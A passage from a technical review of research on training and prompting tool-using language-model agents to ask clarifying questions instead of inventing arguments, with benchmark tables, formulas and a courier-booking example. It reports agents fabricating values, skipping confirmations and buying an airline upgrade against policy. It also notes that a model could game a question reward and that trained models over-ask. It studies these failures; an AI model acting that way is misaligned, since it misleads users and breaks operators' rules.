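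In the last row, xLAM-7B recovered almost nothing. Another group had trained it on the same requests and calls, but without clarification. The result fits the earlier suggestion that training only on complete requests discourages asking, although all the models received the same prompt, which may not have suited xLAM.

Adding the deliberate mistakes seems to have helped a little. On 50 test requests, the untrained model failed to recover all the missing values in 44%. Training on ordinary conversations lowered this to 38%, and including the mistakes lowered it to 32%, a difference of three requests. In a trial where three people each brought ten incomplete requests, the fully trained model recovered 85% of the missing values, compared with 66% for the untrained model.

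### More actions than calling a tool

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Relign, a training method that gives an agent two alternatives to calling a tool, because an agent that can only call tools will make a bad call when a value is missing. The agent can use `TalkToUser` to ask for clarification or `ChangeTools` to look for a more suitable tool.

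The training has two stages. The model first learns from 10,000 examples, of which 4,000 are unchanged, 3,000 have unsuitable tools and 3,000 have missing parameters. It then attempts the same tasks, producing ten responses at a time, and GPT-4o sorts the responses into correct calls, uses of the two new actions, and hallucinated calls. Preference training teaches it to rank them as follows:

$$A_{\text{correct}} > A_{\text{ask or change tools}} > A_{\text{hallucinated}} .$$

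Ranking correct calls above questions should discourage the agent from asking when it could simply act.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 958 tasks: 348 that the agent could solve, 262 with a missing parameter and 348 with unsuitable tools. They measured the proportion of hallucinated calls in each task and averaged it across tasks. The table includes results for StepTool, an earlier method that rewards progress towards completing the task, and for each stage of Relign used alone.

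| Model | Before | StepTool | First stage only | Preference training only | Relign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 52.9% | 23.4% | 46.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 46.5% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 56.2% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 18.3% |

Rewarding task success made almost no difference to hallucinated calls. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, where the models saw examples of the new actions. This makes sense because preference training can only favour a question over an invented value if the model sometimes asks questions.

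Of the training results covered here, these come closest to measuring fabricated arguments, because GPT-4o checked whether values such as user IDs and city names had any basis in the request. However, the hallucination rate also includes wrong tools, repeated calls and formatting errors, and Xu and colleagues give the results for missing parameters only as a chart. A task with no calls counts as zero hallucination, so a model could get a perfect score by never calling a tool. The trained models didn't do this, since the share of tasks completed without a hallucinated result rose from 65.3% to 77.2% for Llama. The baseline models may also be unusually bad. Xu and colleagues had already trained them on ordinary tool-use examples, and found that more such data didn't reduce hallucination.

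The benchmark treats a request with a missing parameter as unsolvable, requiring zero calls. It therefore tests whether the agent stops, but not whether it makes the right call after the user replies. GPT-4o, without this training, had a rate of 8.3%, lower than all three trained models, though it was also the judge.

### Rewarding the question itself

More recent work uses reinforcement learning to reward questions directly. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which turns exam-style questions into conversations. A model removes important details from each question and lists what it removed. During training, a judge model uses this list to set the reward for each turn.

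| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives the right answer | 1.0 |
| Last | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The next table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training with AskToAct and with FATA, a prompt that tells a model to ask a set of questions before answering. The first two columns of figures come from AskBench questions with missing details. The last two come from IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks written for agents.

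| Method | Had every detail before answering | Right answers | Asked on vague tasks | Answered clear tasks directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 33.2% | 64.7% | 100% |
| FATA prompt | 50.3% | 49.1% | 58.8% | 100% |
| AskToAct | 24.0% | 19.7% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 61.5% | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The first column is the best measure of asking. The share of right answers may be inflated, because the training also raised accuracy on complete medical exam questions from 65.3% to 93.6%. That gain is suspiciously large to come from learning to ask. The training questions included medical ones, so they may have taught the subject or overlapped with the test.

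All the IN3 percentages fit a test with just 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If those were the numbers, the drop from 100% to 62.5% on clear tasks means the trained model asked an unneeded question on three of them. It is still plausible that training made the model over-ask, given the rewards. As Zhao and colleagues describe the training, every question in it was flawed in some way, so the model was never rewarded for answering a clear question straight away. SAGE-Agent, covered in the next section, ties its training reward to the agent's uncertainty.

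*Ask, Condition or Abstain*, from August 2026, also rewards a third kind of reply, in which the model states how the answer depends on the missing fact. A courier's agent could use this to quote one price for two parcels and another for three. Booking the pickup requires a single number for `parcel_count`, so the agent would still have to ask, as it would for most calls that change something.

### Prompting compared with training

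A prompt is much easier to try than training, but it adds work to every request. On requests with missing information, Ask-when-Needed raised GPT-4o's average number of steps from 3.00 to 3.86 and o3-mini's from 1.88 to 3.54, partly because the models now asked questions they should have been asking already. Training needs thousands of examples and access to the model's weights, or at least a fine-tuning service. Ross and colleagues trained each model on 64 H100 GPUs for three to four hours, which is modest for a company with its own models. Developers have to repeat the training when they switch to a better model, but they can usually reuse a prompt after only a round of testing.

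Prompts also transferred well between models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same Ask-when-Needed text increased the number of correct questions in seven of eight models. Training transferred to new tools, but less reliably to other kinds of task. AskToAct helped with APIs that weren't in its training data, and Relign lowered Llama's hallucination rate on three unfamiliar API collections by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the model had the correct API's documentation. But on AskBench, which has no tools, AskToAct gave fewer correct answers than the untrained model.

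AskBench also directly compares a prompt with training, assuming that Zhao and colleagues applied the FATA prompt to the same Qwen model. The prompt achieved about 60% of training's improvement in obtaining missing details and caused no unneeded questions on the few clear tasks. The trained model asked too many questions, but ClarifyAgent's results with precise users showed that over-asking isn't specific to training. Both approaches can make a model more likely to ask without making it much better at recognizing when a question is needed. Including complete requests in the training data should help models learn the difference, and the 8-billion-parameter When2Call model's results suggest that it can.

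For the courier, it seems sensible to start with a prompt that tells the model to compare the request with the tool's required fields, particularly if the model is a strong commercial one. Training is more attractive for a company that must run a small model on its own machines. Neither guarantees that the model will ask. Even with Ask-when-Needed, GPT-4o failed to ask the right question for one in ten requests with missing information.

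## Choosing which question to ask and when to stop

A model that has learned to ask questions still has to choose which one to ask and when to stop. Users lose patience, and some can't answer. SAGE-Agent, the system presented in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), makes both decisions by doing calculations on the fields of the tool's schema.

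### How SAGE-Agent scores a question

The agent's model first proposes candidate calls, which may have gaps. Let tool $T_i$ have the fields $\Theta_i = \{\theta_{i,1}, \dots, \theta_{i,m_i}\}$, and let $D_{i,j}(t)$ be the set of values that field $\theta_{i,j}$ can still take after $t$ questions. A candidate call $c_i$ is a partial function: it gives each field either an allowed value or the symbol $\bot$, which means "unspecified". Each candidate gets a certainty score

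$$\pi_i(t) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{i,j}(t),$$

where $p_{i,j}(t)$ is

- 1 if the field has a value;
- $1/|D_{i,j}(t)|$ if it is unspecified and has a finite number of possible values;
- $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ if it is unspecified and open-ended, like a free-text note.

The agent scales the scores so that they add up to 1 across the candidates. If the best score reaches a set threshold, it runs that call. Otherwise, the model writes five questions, each labelled with the fields it is about, and the agent scores them by their expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

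$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_i \pi_i(t \mid q, r)\Big] - \max_i \pi_i(t).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ is the user's reply, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over possible replies. The formula gives the expected rise in the best candidate's score. The information is called "perfect" because the calculation assumes the user answers clearly and truthfully.

Without a penalty, the agent might keep asking about the same field. Let $A(q)$ be the set of fields that $q$ is about, and $n_a(t)$ the number of times the agent has already asked about field $a$. The penalty is

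$$\mathrm{Cost}(q,t) = \lambda \sum_{a \in A(q)} n_a(t),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The agent asks the question with the highest value after the penalty. It stops asking and runs its best candidate when

$$\max_q\big[\mathrm{EVPI}(q) - \mathrm{Cost}(q,t)\big] < \alpha \max_i \pi_i(t),$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$, or when it reaches a maximum number of questions.

The main weakness for preventing hallucinated arguments is that the first case of $p_{i,j}$ treats any filled field as certain, even if the model made up the value. The invented call at the start of the pickup example has a value in every field, so if it were the only candidate, its score would be 1 and the agent would run it without asking. SAGE-Agent can choose well which missing value to ask about, but it relies on the model to leave unknown fields empty. A working record that requires evidence for each value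 would be a better input than the model's own candidates.

### The pickup example in numbers

Suppose the customer has confirmed the date and the number of parcels, but the agent doesn't know which of two addresses or which of three time windows to use. That leaves six possible calls, each with a score of 1/6.

A clear answer about the window leaves two calls, one for each address, with a score of 1/2 each. The best score rises from 1/6 to 1/2, so the question is worth 1/2 − 1/6 = 0.33. A clear answer about the address leaves three calls with a score of 1/3 each, so that question is worth 1/3 − 1/6 = 0.17. The agent asks about the window first because that field has more possible values.

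The customer replies, "It depends on my shift." This answer rules nothing out, but the penalty applies because the agent has now asked about the window once.

| Situation | Window question | Address question | Stop below | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.017 | Ask about the window |
| Unclear answer about the window | 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.017 | Ask about the address |
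| Customer says Mill Lane | 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17 | Settled | 0.033 | Ask about the window again |
| Second unclear answer | 0.67 − 1.0 = −0.33 | Settled | 0.033 | Run the best candidate |

In the last row, three calls remain, each with a score of 1/3. After two attempts to find out the time, the agent runs one of these calls, and the customer gets a made-up time window with a one in three chance of being right. This assumes that the threshold for running a call without further questions is above 1/3.

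Each question in the example covers one field, but SAGE-Agent's questions may cover several. Asking "Which address, and what time of day?" would be worth 6/6 − 1/6 = 0.83, with no penalty because the agent hasn't asked about either field before. The formula therefore favours long questions, although people sometimes answer only part of one.

The published advice on $\alpha$ also seems backwards. According to the appendix, $\alpha$ should be chosen by how critical the task is, and a large $\alpha$ makes the agent ask more questions. But in the stopping formula, a larger $\alpha$ raises the threshold a question has to meet, so the agent stops sooner. With any $\alpha$ above 0.5, the agent in the table would guess the window after a single unclear answer.

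### When a wrong call does harm

SAGE-Agent's underlying objective scores a call 1 if it matches the user's intent and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong booking therefore scores the same as no booking, which encourages guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues described.

Suppose instead that a correct pickup is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and not booking is worth 0. If the best candidate has probability $p$ of being right, running it is worth more than not booking only when

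$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If sending a van to the wrong house does three times as much harm as a correct pickup does good ($L = 3$), $p$ has to be above 0.75. A guess with a one-in-three chance of being right fails this test whenever $L$ is above 0.5.

Adding $L$ to the formula creates another problem. With $L = 3$, the agent shouldn't book when its chance of being correct is 1/6, nor after learning only the window (1/2) or only the address (1/3). Since neither answer alone would change its decision, a calculation that considers only one question at a time gives each question a value of zero. The agent then gives up without asking anything, even though asking both questions would lead to a correct booking.

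When an action is hard to undo, it seems better to decide separately which question to ask and when to stop asking. The agent can choose its next question by its value, but it shouldn't act just because it has run out of useful questions. If a booking still lacks a required field, a controller that forbids incomplete calls would hold it, and the agent could save a draft or pass the customer to a person.

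An agent has less reason to ask if the customer can easily correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and being corrected. It was tested on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, in one version where the first answer was final and another where the user could reject it and explain why. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were possible. By the same reasoning, an agent could reasonably propose an afternoon pickup without asking first if the customer sees the proposal before the van sets off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it could also miss pairs of questions that are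 useful only together.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a stopping rule that takes the stakes into account. Their agent asks a question only if the expected gain in reward exceeds a fixed penalty per question. It played two guessing games, one with 100 animals and a reward of 1 for the right answer, the other with 15 diseases and a reward of 10. In one example, the agent guessed the animal when it was only 55% confident, because further questions would have added too little expected reward. In the disease game, it kept asking questions after reaching 90% confidence and changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one. An agent told to stop at 90% would have asked nine more questions about the animal and got the diagnosis wrong.

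The averages only partly fit this pattern. In both games, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 asked more questions under this rule than under the 90% rule, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked fewer.

| Model and rule | Questions, animals | Questions, diagnosis | Correct, animals | Correct, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stop at 90% confidence | 8.5 | 6.5 | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, value of information | 11.5 | 8.0 | 74% | 78% |
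| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stop at 90% confidence | 11.3 | 9.3 | 36% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, value of information | 4.2 | 7.0 | 15% | 50% |

Gemini shifted its effort from the animals to the patients, as the theory predicts. GPT-4.1 didn't, though it was more accurate in both games. The rule also did badly when the penalty for asking questions was high. With 0.20 deducted per question, Gemini ended up with a negative total, worse than if it had asked nothing. A wrong diagnosis earned zero, so the experiment doesn't test what an agent should do when a mistake is worse than not acting.

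### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a benchmark they built from existing collections of tool calls. It has 92 tools for editing documents, controlling a vehicle, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. Some requests are complete, some are ambiguous, and others would cause an error if the agent followed them literally. To make the ambiguous document requests, the researchers hid up to three arguments of a successful call, had GPT-4o write five requests that left them out, and had a person pick the best one. A language model simulates the user and answers the agent's questions.

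The main measure, coverage, is the share of tool calls with the correct parameters. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Method | Coverage, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 |
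| Basic agent with schema details in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

ProCOT prompts the model to look for ambiguities before it calls a tool. Active Task Disambiguation generates several interpretations of the request and looks for the question that best separates them.

The paper reports a 7–39% relative improvement in coverage, which amounts to 4.0 percentage points over the best baseline and 16.9 over the basic agent. About three quarters of the larger gain came from putting schema details in the prompt, which doesn't require scoring questions. The 4.0-point lead over the best baseline is uncertain. If the margins reported with the results describe the spread across the 213 ambiguous requests, the lead is a little under two standard errors. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, it was only 2.1 points.

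The drop in questions is more impressive. Adding schema details alone barely changed the number of questions, but SAGE-Agent asked about half as many as the basic agent. The repetition penalty explains only part of the drop. When Suri and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 on samples of 70 requests, the agent asked 18% fewer questions on ambiguous requests and 27% fewer on complete ones, while accuracy changed by less than 3%.

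SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions on complete requests, where the ideal is zero. Each task included an average of 2.4 follow-up requests, so this is roughly one unneeded question per conversation. The open-ended case in the certainty formula may partly explain this. The product covers every field in $\Theta_i$, including optional ones, so an empty "note to the driver" would cut the score by a factor of 10,000.

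Coverage doesn't measure fabrication directly. About 40% of SAGE-Agent's calls on ambiguous requests were wrong or missing, but the scores don't distinguish invented values from misread values or wrong tool choices.

### Certainty as a training reward

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on 9,000 examples from When2Call, where the right response may be a tool call, a question or a refusal. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each request and strengthens those that score above the group's average.

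A response earns up to 1.5 points for its format, up to 1 for matching the correct tool call, and up to 2 for being the right kind of response. The last part is then multiplied by

$$\mathrm{Cert} = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{for a tool call} \\ 1-\pi & \text{for a question} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the certainty of the call. When the model asks a question, it also writes the call it has in mind, with a marker for each unknown value, and $\pi$ comes from that call. In the pickup example, a question asked with both the address and the window unknown would earn 2 × (1 − 1/6) = 1.67 points for being the right kind of response. With only the window unknown, it would earn 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33.

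Invented values count as certain here too. The training labels discourage them, because a tool call earns no reward for response type when the correct response is a question, however certain the call looks. The model could also exploit the reward for its question by marking extra fields as unknown, since it writes the draft call that determines that reward.

When2Call accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers tested the models.

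| Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Certainty-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, model writes its own response | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 3B, multiple choice | 39.5% | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| 3B, comparing probabilities | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B, model writes its own response | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| 7B, multiple choice | 39.7% | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| 7B, comparing probabilities | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

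The headline gains, from 36.5% to 65.2% and from 36.7% to 62.9%, come from the test closest to real use, in which the model writes its own response. Ordinary training accounts for 18.5 points of the 3B model's 28.7-point gain. In the test that compares the probabilities of prepared responses, certainty weighting did slightly worse than the ordinary reward. The figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are probably higher than a typical run would give. Like the other When2Call results, they don't measure how often the model invents arguments.

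### Rewarding information gain

A method published in June 2026 doesn't need a list of possible values. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. The reward for a question is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\log P_\theta(g^*_j \mid x_t, Q_t, A_t, g^*_{<j}) - \log P_\theta(g^*_j \mid x_t, g^*_{<j})\Big].$$

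Here $g^*_1, \dots, g^*_L$ are the tokens of a text that states the user's true goal, $L$ is now the length of that text, and $g^*_{<j}$ are the tokens before the $j$th. The conversation so far is $x_t$, the question and its answer are $Q_t$ and $A_t$, and $P_\theta$ is the clarifier's own probability. The reward is positive if the question and answer make the true goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier stays silent.

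In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and has already given the size and colour. Asking them to confirm those details earns −0.05, while asking how they want to pay earns 0.65 because the reply reveals the gift card number.

Training the clarifier requires the true goal and a simulated user who isn't too helpful. With an ordinary simulated user, the clarifier learned to ask "Is there any additional information?" repeatedly, because the user would then reveal the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues switched to a strict simulated user who answers such questions with "No, that's all."

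The clarifier was tested with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, and the agents were given vague versions of the users' instructions.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained 1.7B clarifier | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

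The average gain of 3.7 percentage points counts both domains equally, and it would be about 2.6 points if every task had the same weight. Training had a clear effect on the questions, since the larger untrained model asked twice as many and produced no average gain. But the weakest agents had little to gain from answers. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and only 18.0% when the user stated everything at the start.

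A more serious limitation is that the clarifier can ask only after the agent has called a tool. In one failure described in the paper, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, but it wasn't clear whether that limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the budget. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that it must get the customer's confirmation before buying. SAGE-Agent asks before it runs a call, which is the right order for `book_pickup`. The clarifier is better suited to agents that begin with harmless lookups.

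Deng and colleagues score each question with the same model they are training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, warn that such a reward can drift as the model changes, so they score with a frozen copy instead. Drift doesn't seem to have caused trouble for Deng and colleagues, whose reward rose steadily during training. Li, Wu and Meng also add a separate reward for deciding when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions in a financial dataset, but also on 26% of the clear ones.

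### Information that doesn't change the decision

The answer to a question can tell an agent something about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive helps the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer doesn't.

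Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that seeks information for its own sake. With the most generous limits on message length, Llama 3.1 8B asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553 for correctness under the original version. Under the information-seeking version, it asked many more questions (9.1) and scored slightly lower (0.536). SAGE-Agent's formula mostly avoids such extra questions, since it bases a question's value on the score of the best call and considers only fields that appear in a call.

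The value of an answer also depends on what the agent does with it. CLEAT therefore measures this value by running the agent from the same point in a conversation, several times with a given question asked first and several times without, and taking the difference between the average results. A small controller learns to predict this difference and asks the question only when the prediction is positive. The agent trains on the same runs, so the controller needs fresh measurements as the agent improves. With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. This approach could reveal that a model tends to put the customer's answer in the wrong field, which can't be calculated from the schema. But it needs an environment where the agent can replay the same conversation many times.

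### Testing the assumptions

SAGE-Agent treats all possible values of a field as equally likely. If nearly all of a customer's past pickups were from Mill Lane, the agent might reasonably give that address a probability of 95%. Once it knew the window, the address question would be worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is below the stopping level of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the agent would book Mill Lane without asking. With equal probabilities, the question is worth 0.5 and the agent asks. More realistic probabilities would reduce the number of questions, but they would also let the agent fill in the usual address without asking, even though past pickups alone don't justify that.

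Dong and colleagues had the model estimate these probabilities, and found the estimates reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. An overconfident estimate would make the agent stop asking questions too early.

The formula also multiplies the fields' probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose the courier visits Mill Lane only in the morning and Station Road only in the afternoon and evening. Only three calls are then possible instead of six, and the window determines the address. An agent that assumed independence would still ask about the address, or might book a pickup that the courier doesn't offer. SAGE-Agent can avoid this by removing values that an earlier answer rules out, but only if it has access to the courier's timetable.

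Where no such rules link the fields, treating them separately may even help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Keeping a separate estimate for each preference worked substantially better than keeping one for the whole set, though the gap narrowed when the model had seen examples of other users.

The most harmful assumption in the pickup example is that all errors are equally bad. A van sent to the wrong house is useless, but if it goes to the right house in the wrong part of the day, someone may still be home. Suppose a fully correct booking is worth 1, the right address with the wrong window is worth 0.5, and the wrong address is worth 0.

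| What the agent knows | Expected value of its best booking | Gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/6 × 1 + 2/6 × 0.5 = 0.33 | |
| The window | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The address | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67 | 0.33 |

The values of the two questions have swapped, so the agent should now ask about the address first. A developer could get this result by giving SAGE-Agent a loss for each field. This takes a few minutes for a form with four fields and probably helps more than better probability estimates.

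*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea in its Ask2Decide benchmark. The agent has to make a plan using some facts that only a human operator knows. An optimisation program calculates how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stayed unknown, and this loss is the value of asking about it. The benchmark also includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged, so an agent gains nothing extra by asking about everything.

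An easier option is to describe in the prompt how much of a burden questions are to the user. *LHAW* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, presenting the user in one version as available to answer questions and in another as a busy executive. The agent gained more from each question as the user's time seemed more valuable. However, the busy-executive prompt also included an instruction to "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details, so an agent could treat the time window as a minor detail and invent one.

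## Running the loop in program code

Whether the instruction is to "make a reasonable assumption" or to ask the user, the model still decides when a value is good enough. A controller instead decides this by fixed rules after every message.

Genie, a system from Stanford University, runs the loop in program code. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules in full and reports a test with 62 people.

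### How Genie divides the work

The developer writes a worksheet for each task, which lists the fields and some settings for each one. Stanford's *Quickstart Guide* compares worksheets to web forms, which also have optional fields and parts that appear only after certain answers. A worksheet for `book_pickup` could use the settings like this:

| Setting | Effect | In the pickup example |
|---|---|---|
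| Type | Restricts the value | `parcel_count` takes a whole number |
| Condition | Decides whether the field applies | Ask for a gate code only if the house has a gate |
| Required | Holds the action until the field has a value | All four original fields |
| Don't ask | Stores a value the customer offers, but never asks for one | A note to the driver |
| Confirmation | Makes the agent check the value with the customer | The address, if the developer wants a separate check |
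| Action | Runs code once the field has a value | Check that the courier serves the address |

Each turn then has three steps:

1. The model translates the customer's message into short Python statements, such as `parcel_count = 3`. It sees the current record, the agent's last message and the new message. Its prompt tells it not to assume any value and says that it can leave fields empty.
2. The controller applies the statements to the record, checks types and conditions, and lists what the agent should do next.
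3. The model phrases that list as a reply.

The controller builds its list in a fixed order:

1. If the customer asked a question, run the lookup and report the answer. If the lookup itself lacks a required value, ask for that.
2. Go through the fields that the customer has just filled. Ask for confirmation where the worksheet demands it, and otherwise run any code attached to the field.
3. Run the action of every worksheet that is now complete.
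4. Find the first required field without a value and ask for it.

The controller, not the model, determines whether the agent asks a question or acts. Customers can still give their details in any order, because the controller checks only which fields are empty. The questions follow the order of the fields in the worksheet, though a developer could replace the fourth step with one of the calculations from the previous section.

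### The pickup, turn by turn

Suppose the pickup worksheet ends with a field called `confirm`, which Genie fills only when the customer approves all the other values. A conversation could then go as follows.

| What the customer does | Model's update | Controller's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a collection on Friday | `date = 2026-12-11` | Ask for the address |
| Chooses Mill Lane and asks how late the courier collects | `address = "14 Mill Lane"`, plus a question to look up | Report the answer, then ask for the time window |
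| Chooses the evening | `time_window = "evening"` | Ask for the number of parcels |
| Says there are three | `parcel_count = 3` | Ask the customer to confirm all four values |
| Changes the day to Monday | `date = 2026-12-14` | Ask for confirmation again, with the new date |
| Says yes | `confirm = True` | Run `book_pickup` and report the booking |

The correction needs no special branch. It overwrites one field and leaves `confirm` empty, so the agent asks for confirmation again at the fourth step. In one of Genie's sample conversations, a user changes the time, the party size and the date of a restaurant booking and then adds three special requests. The agent asks for confirmation seven times, which is tedious but means the user has approved the final version.

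A correction can also make another value wrong. If the courier doesn't collect on Monday evenings, the time window is no longer valid, and Genie's standard policy doesn't detect this. The developer would have to attach code to the date field that checks the timetable and clears the window if necessary.

Suppose the customer refuses to say how many parcels there are. The model has nothing to write, so `parcel_count` stays empty and the controller asks the same question again. Genie lets a developer mark a field as optional, so that the agent asks but accepts a refusal, but the courier needs this number. If the working record marks the field as `declined`, the controller could offer to take the booking by phone instead.

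Here is a small controller that uses this state, for a record whose fields are all required.

```python
def next_step(record):
    for name, field in record.fields.items():
        if field.state == "declined":
            return "offer_alternative", name
        if field.state == "unfilled" or not is_valid(name, field.value):
            return "ask", name
    values = {name: field.value for name, field in record.fields.items()}
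    if record.confirmed_values != values:
        return "confirm", values
    return "run", values
```

`confirmed_values` is a copy of the values that the customer last approved. If the customer later corrects a value, the copy no longer matches the current values, so the function asks for confirmation again. A yes-or-no flag would be riskier because it could remain set to "yes" after the customer had changed the date. The function also needs a branch for a customer who answers "no" without correcting anything. In one of Genie's example worksheets, the agent then asks for the reason and closes the task.

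### The user study

Joshi and colleagues compared Genie with GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary function calling. They recruited 42 people online to book a restaurant or submit a ticket to a university's student services, and 20 university students to enrol in two courses. Each person used one randomly assigned system through the same web page. The researchers then read the conversations and judged whether each user had reached the goal with the right values.

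| Task | Goal reached, GPT-4 Turbo | Goal reached, Genie | Conversations with hallucinations, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% | 91.6% | 5 of 10 |
| Ticket submission | 0% | 80.0% | 4 of 11 |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% | 7 of 10 |
| Overall | 21.8% | 82.8% | 16 of 31 |

(A rate of 54.5% fits 6 conversations out of 11 but no whole number out of 10, so the restaurant and ticket counts in the last column may be the wrong way round. The total would be the same.)

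The paper and its appendices give no comparable count of hallucinations for Genie, so the study shows that Genie completed far more tasks but not how much less it fabricated. The count for GPT-4 Turbo covers any invented information, including things it only told the user, though some inventions did reach a tool call. One student asked for the maximum number of units for a course, and the agent enrolled them for five, which it described as the typical maximum. In another conversation, Genie looked up the same course and reported a maximum of four.

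GPT-4 Turbo also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations in all three tasks. Genie's rules are designed to prevent both, which probably explains much of the gap in completed tasks.

The systems differed in more than the controller. Genie's model received worked examples for each task, a compact record, and instructions for one turn at a time, whereas GPT-4 Turbo received all the instructions at once. Both could use the same lookup component. Joshi and colleagues didn't test a version of Genie in which the model chose the next step, so the controller's share of the 61-point gap is unknown. The GPT-4 Turbo version dates from April 2024, and a current model would probably do much better without help.

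Genie made the choice of model less important. On StarV2, an older benchmark of service conversations, Genie with the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored within 3 points of Genie with GPT-4 Turbo in each of three domains. It also beat GPT-4 Turbo with function calling in all three. This suggests that a company could run a controller with a fairly cheap model, at least for simple forms.

### Genie's remaining errors and its cost

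Genie's model still had to translate each message correctly. It got 91.4% of its choices right, where a choice is a tool call, a lookup or a field value. The rate was lowest for ticket submission, at 85.8%, and Joshi and colleagues sorted the errors there by type:

- 43% involved a lookup that was wrong, irrelevant or missing;
- 21% were wrong tool calls;
- 21% occurred when a user refused to give required information and the agent couldn't continue;
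- 14% occurred when the model updated an existing worksheet instead of starting a new one.

These percentages are consistent with a total of 14 errors, three of them refusals. That is too few to estimate how often customers refuse, but it shows that some people refuse even in a study, where they have little reason to guard their details.

One conversation about a leave of absence went wrong in a different way. The user wanted to know how to request one, but Genie stored the sentence "I just need to know how to do it" as the description of the issue and filed a ticket. The required field contained the user's own words, but the user got a transaction number instead of an answer.

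Genie calls the model twice per turn, once to update the record (1.1 seconds on average) and once to write the reply (4.3 seconds). Joshi and colleagues put the extra cost and delay at about 25% compared with function calling. Writing the reply takes most of the time, so a developer could save some of it by using fixed wording for simple questions like "How many parcels are there?"

### Where the check has to sit

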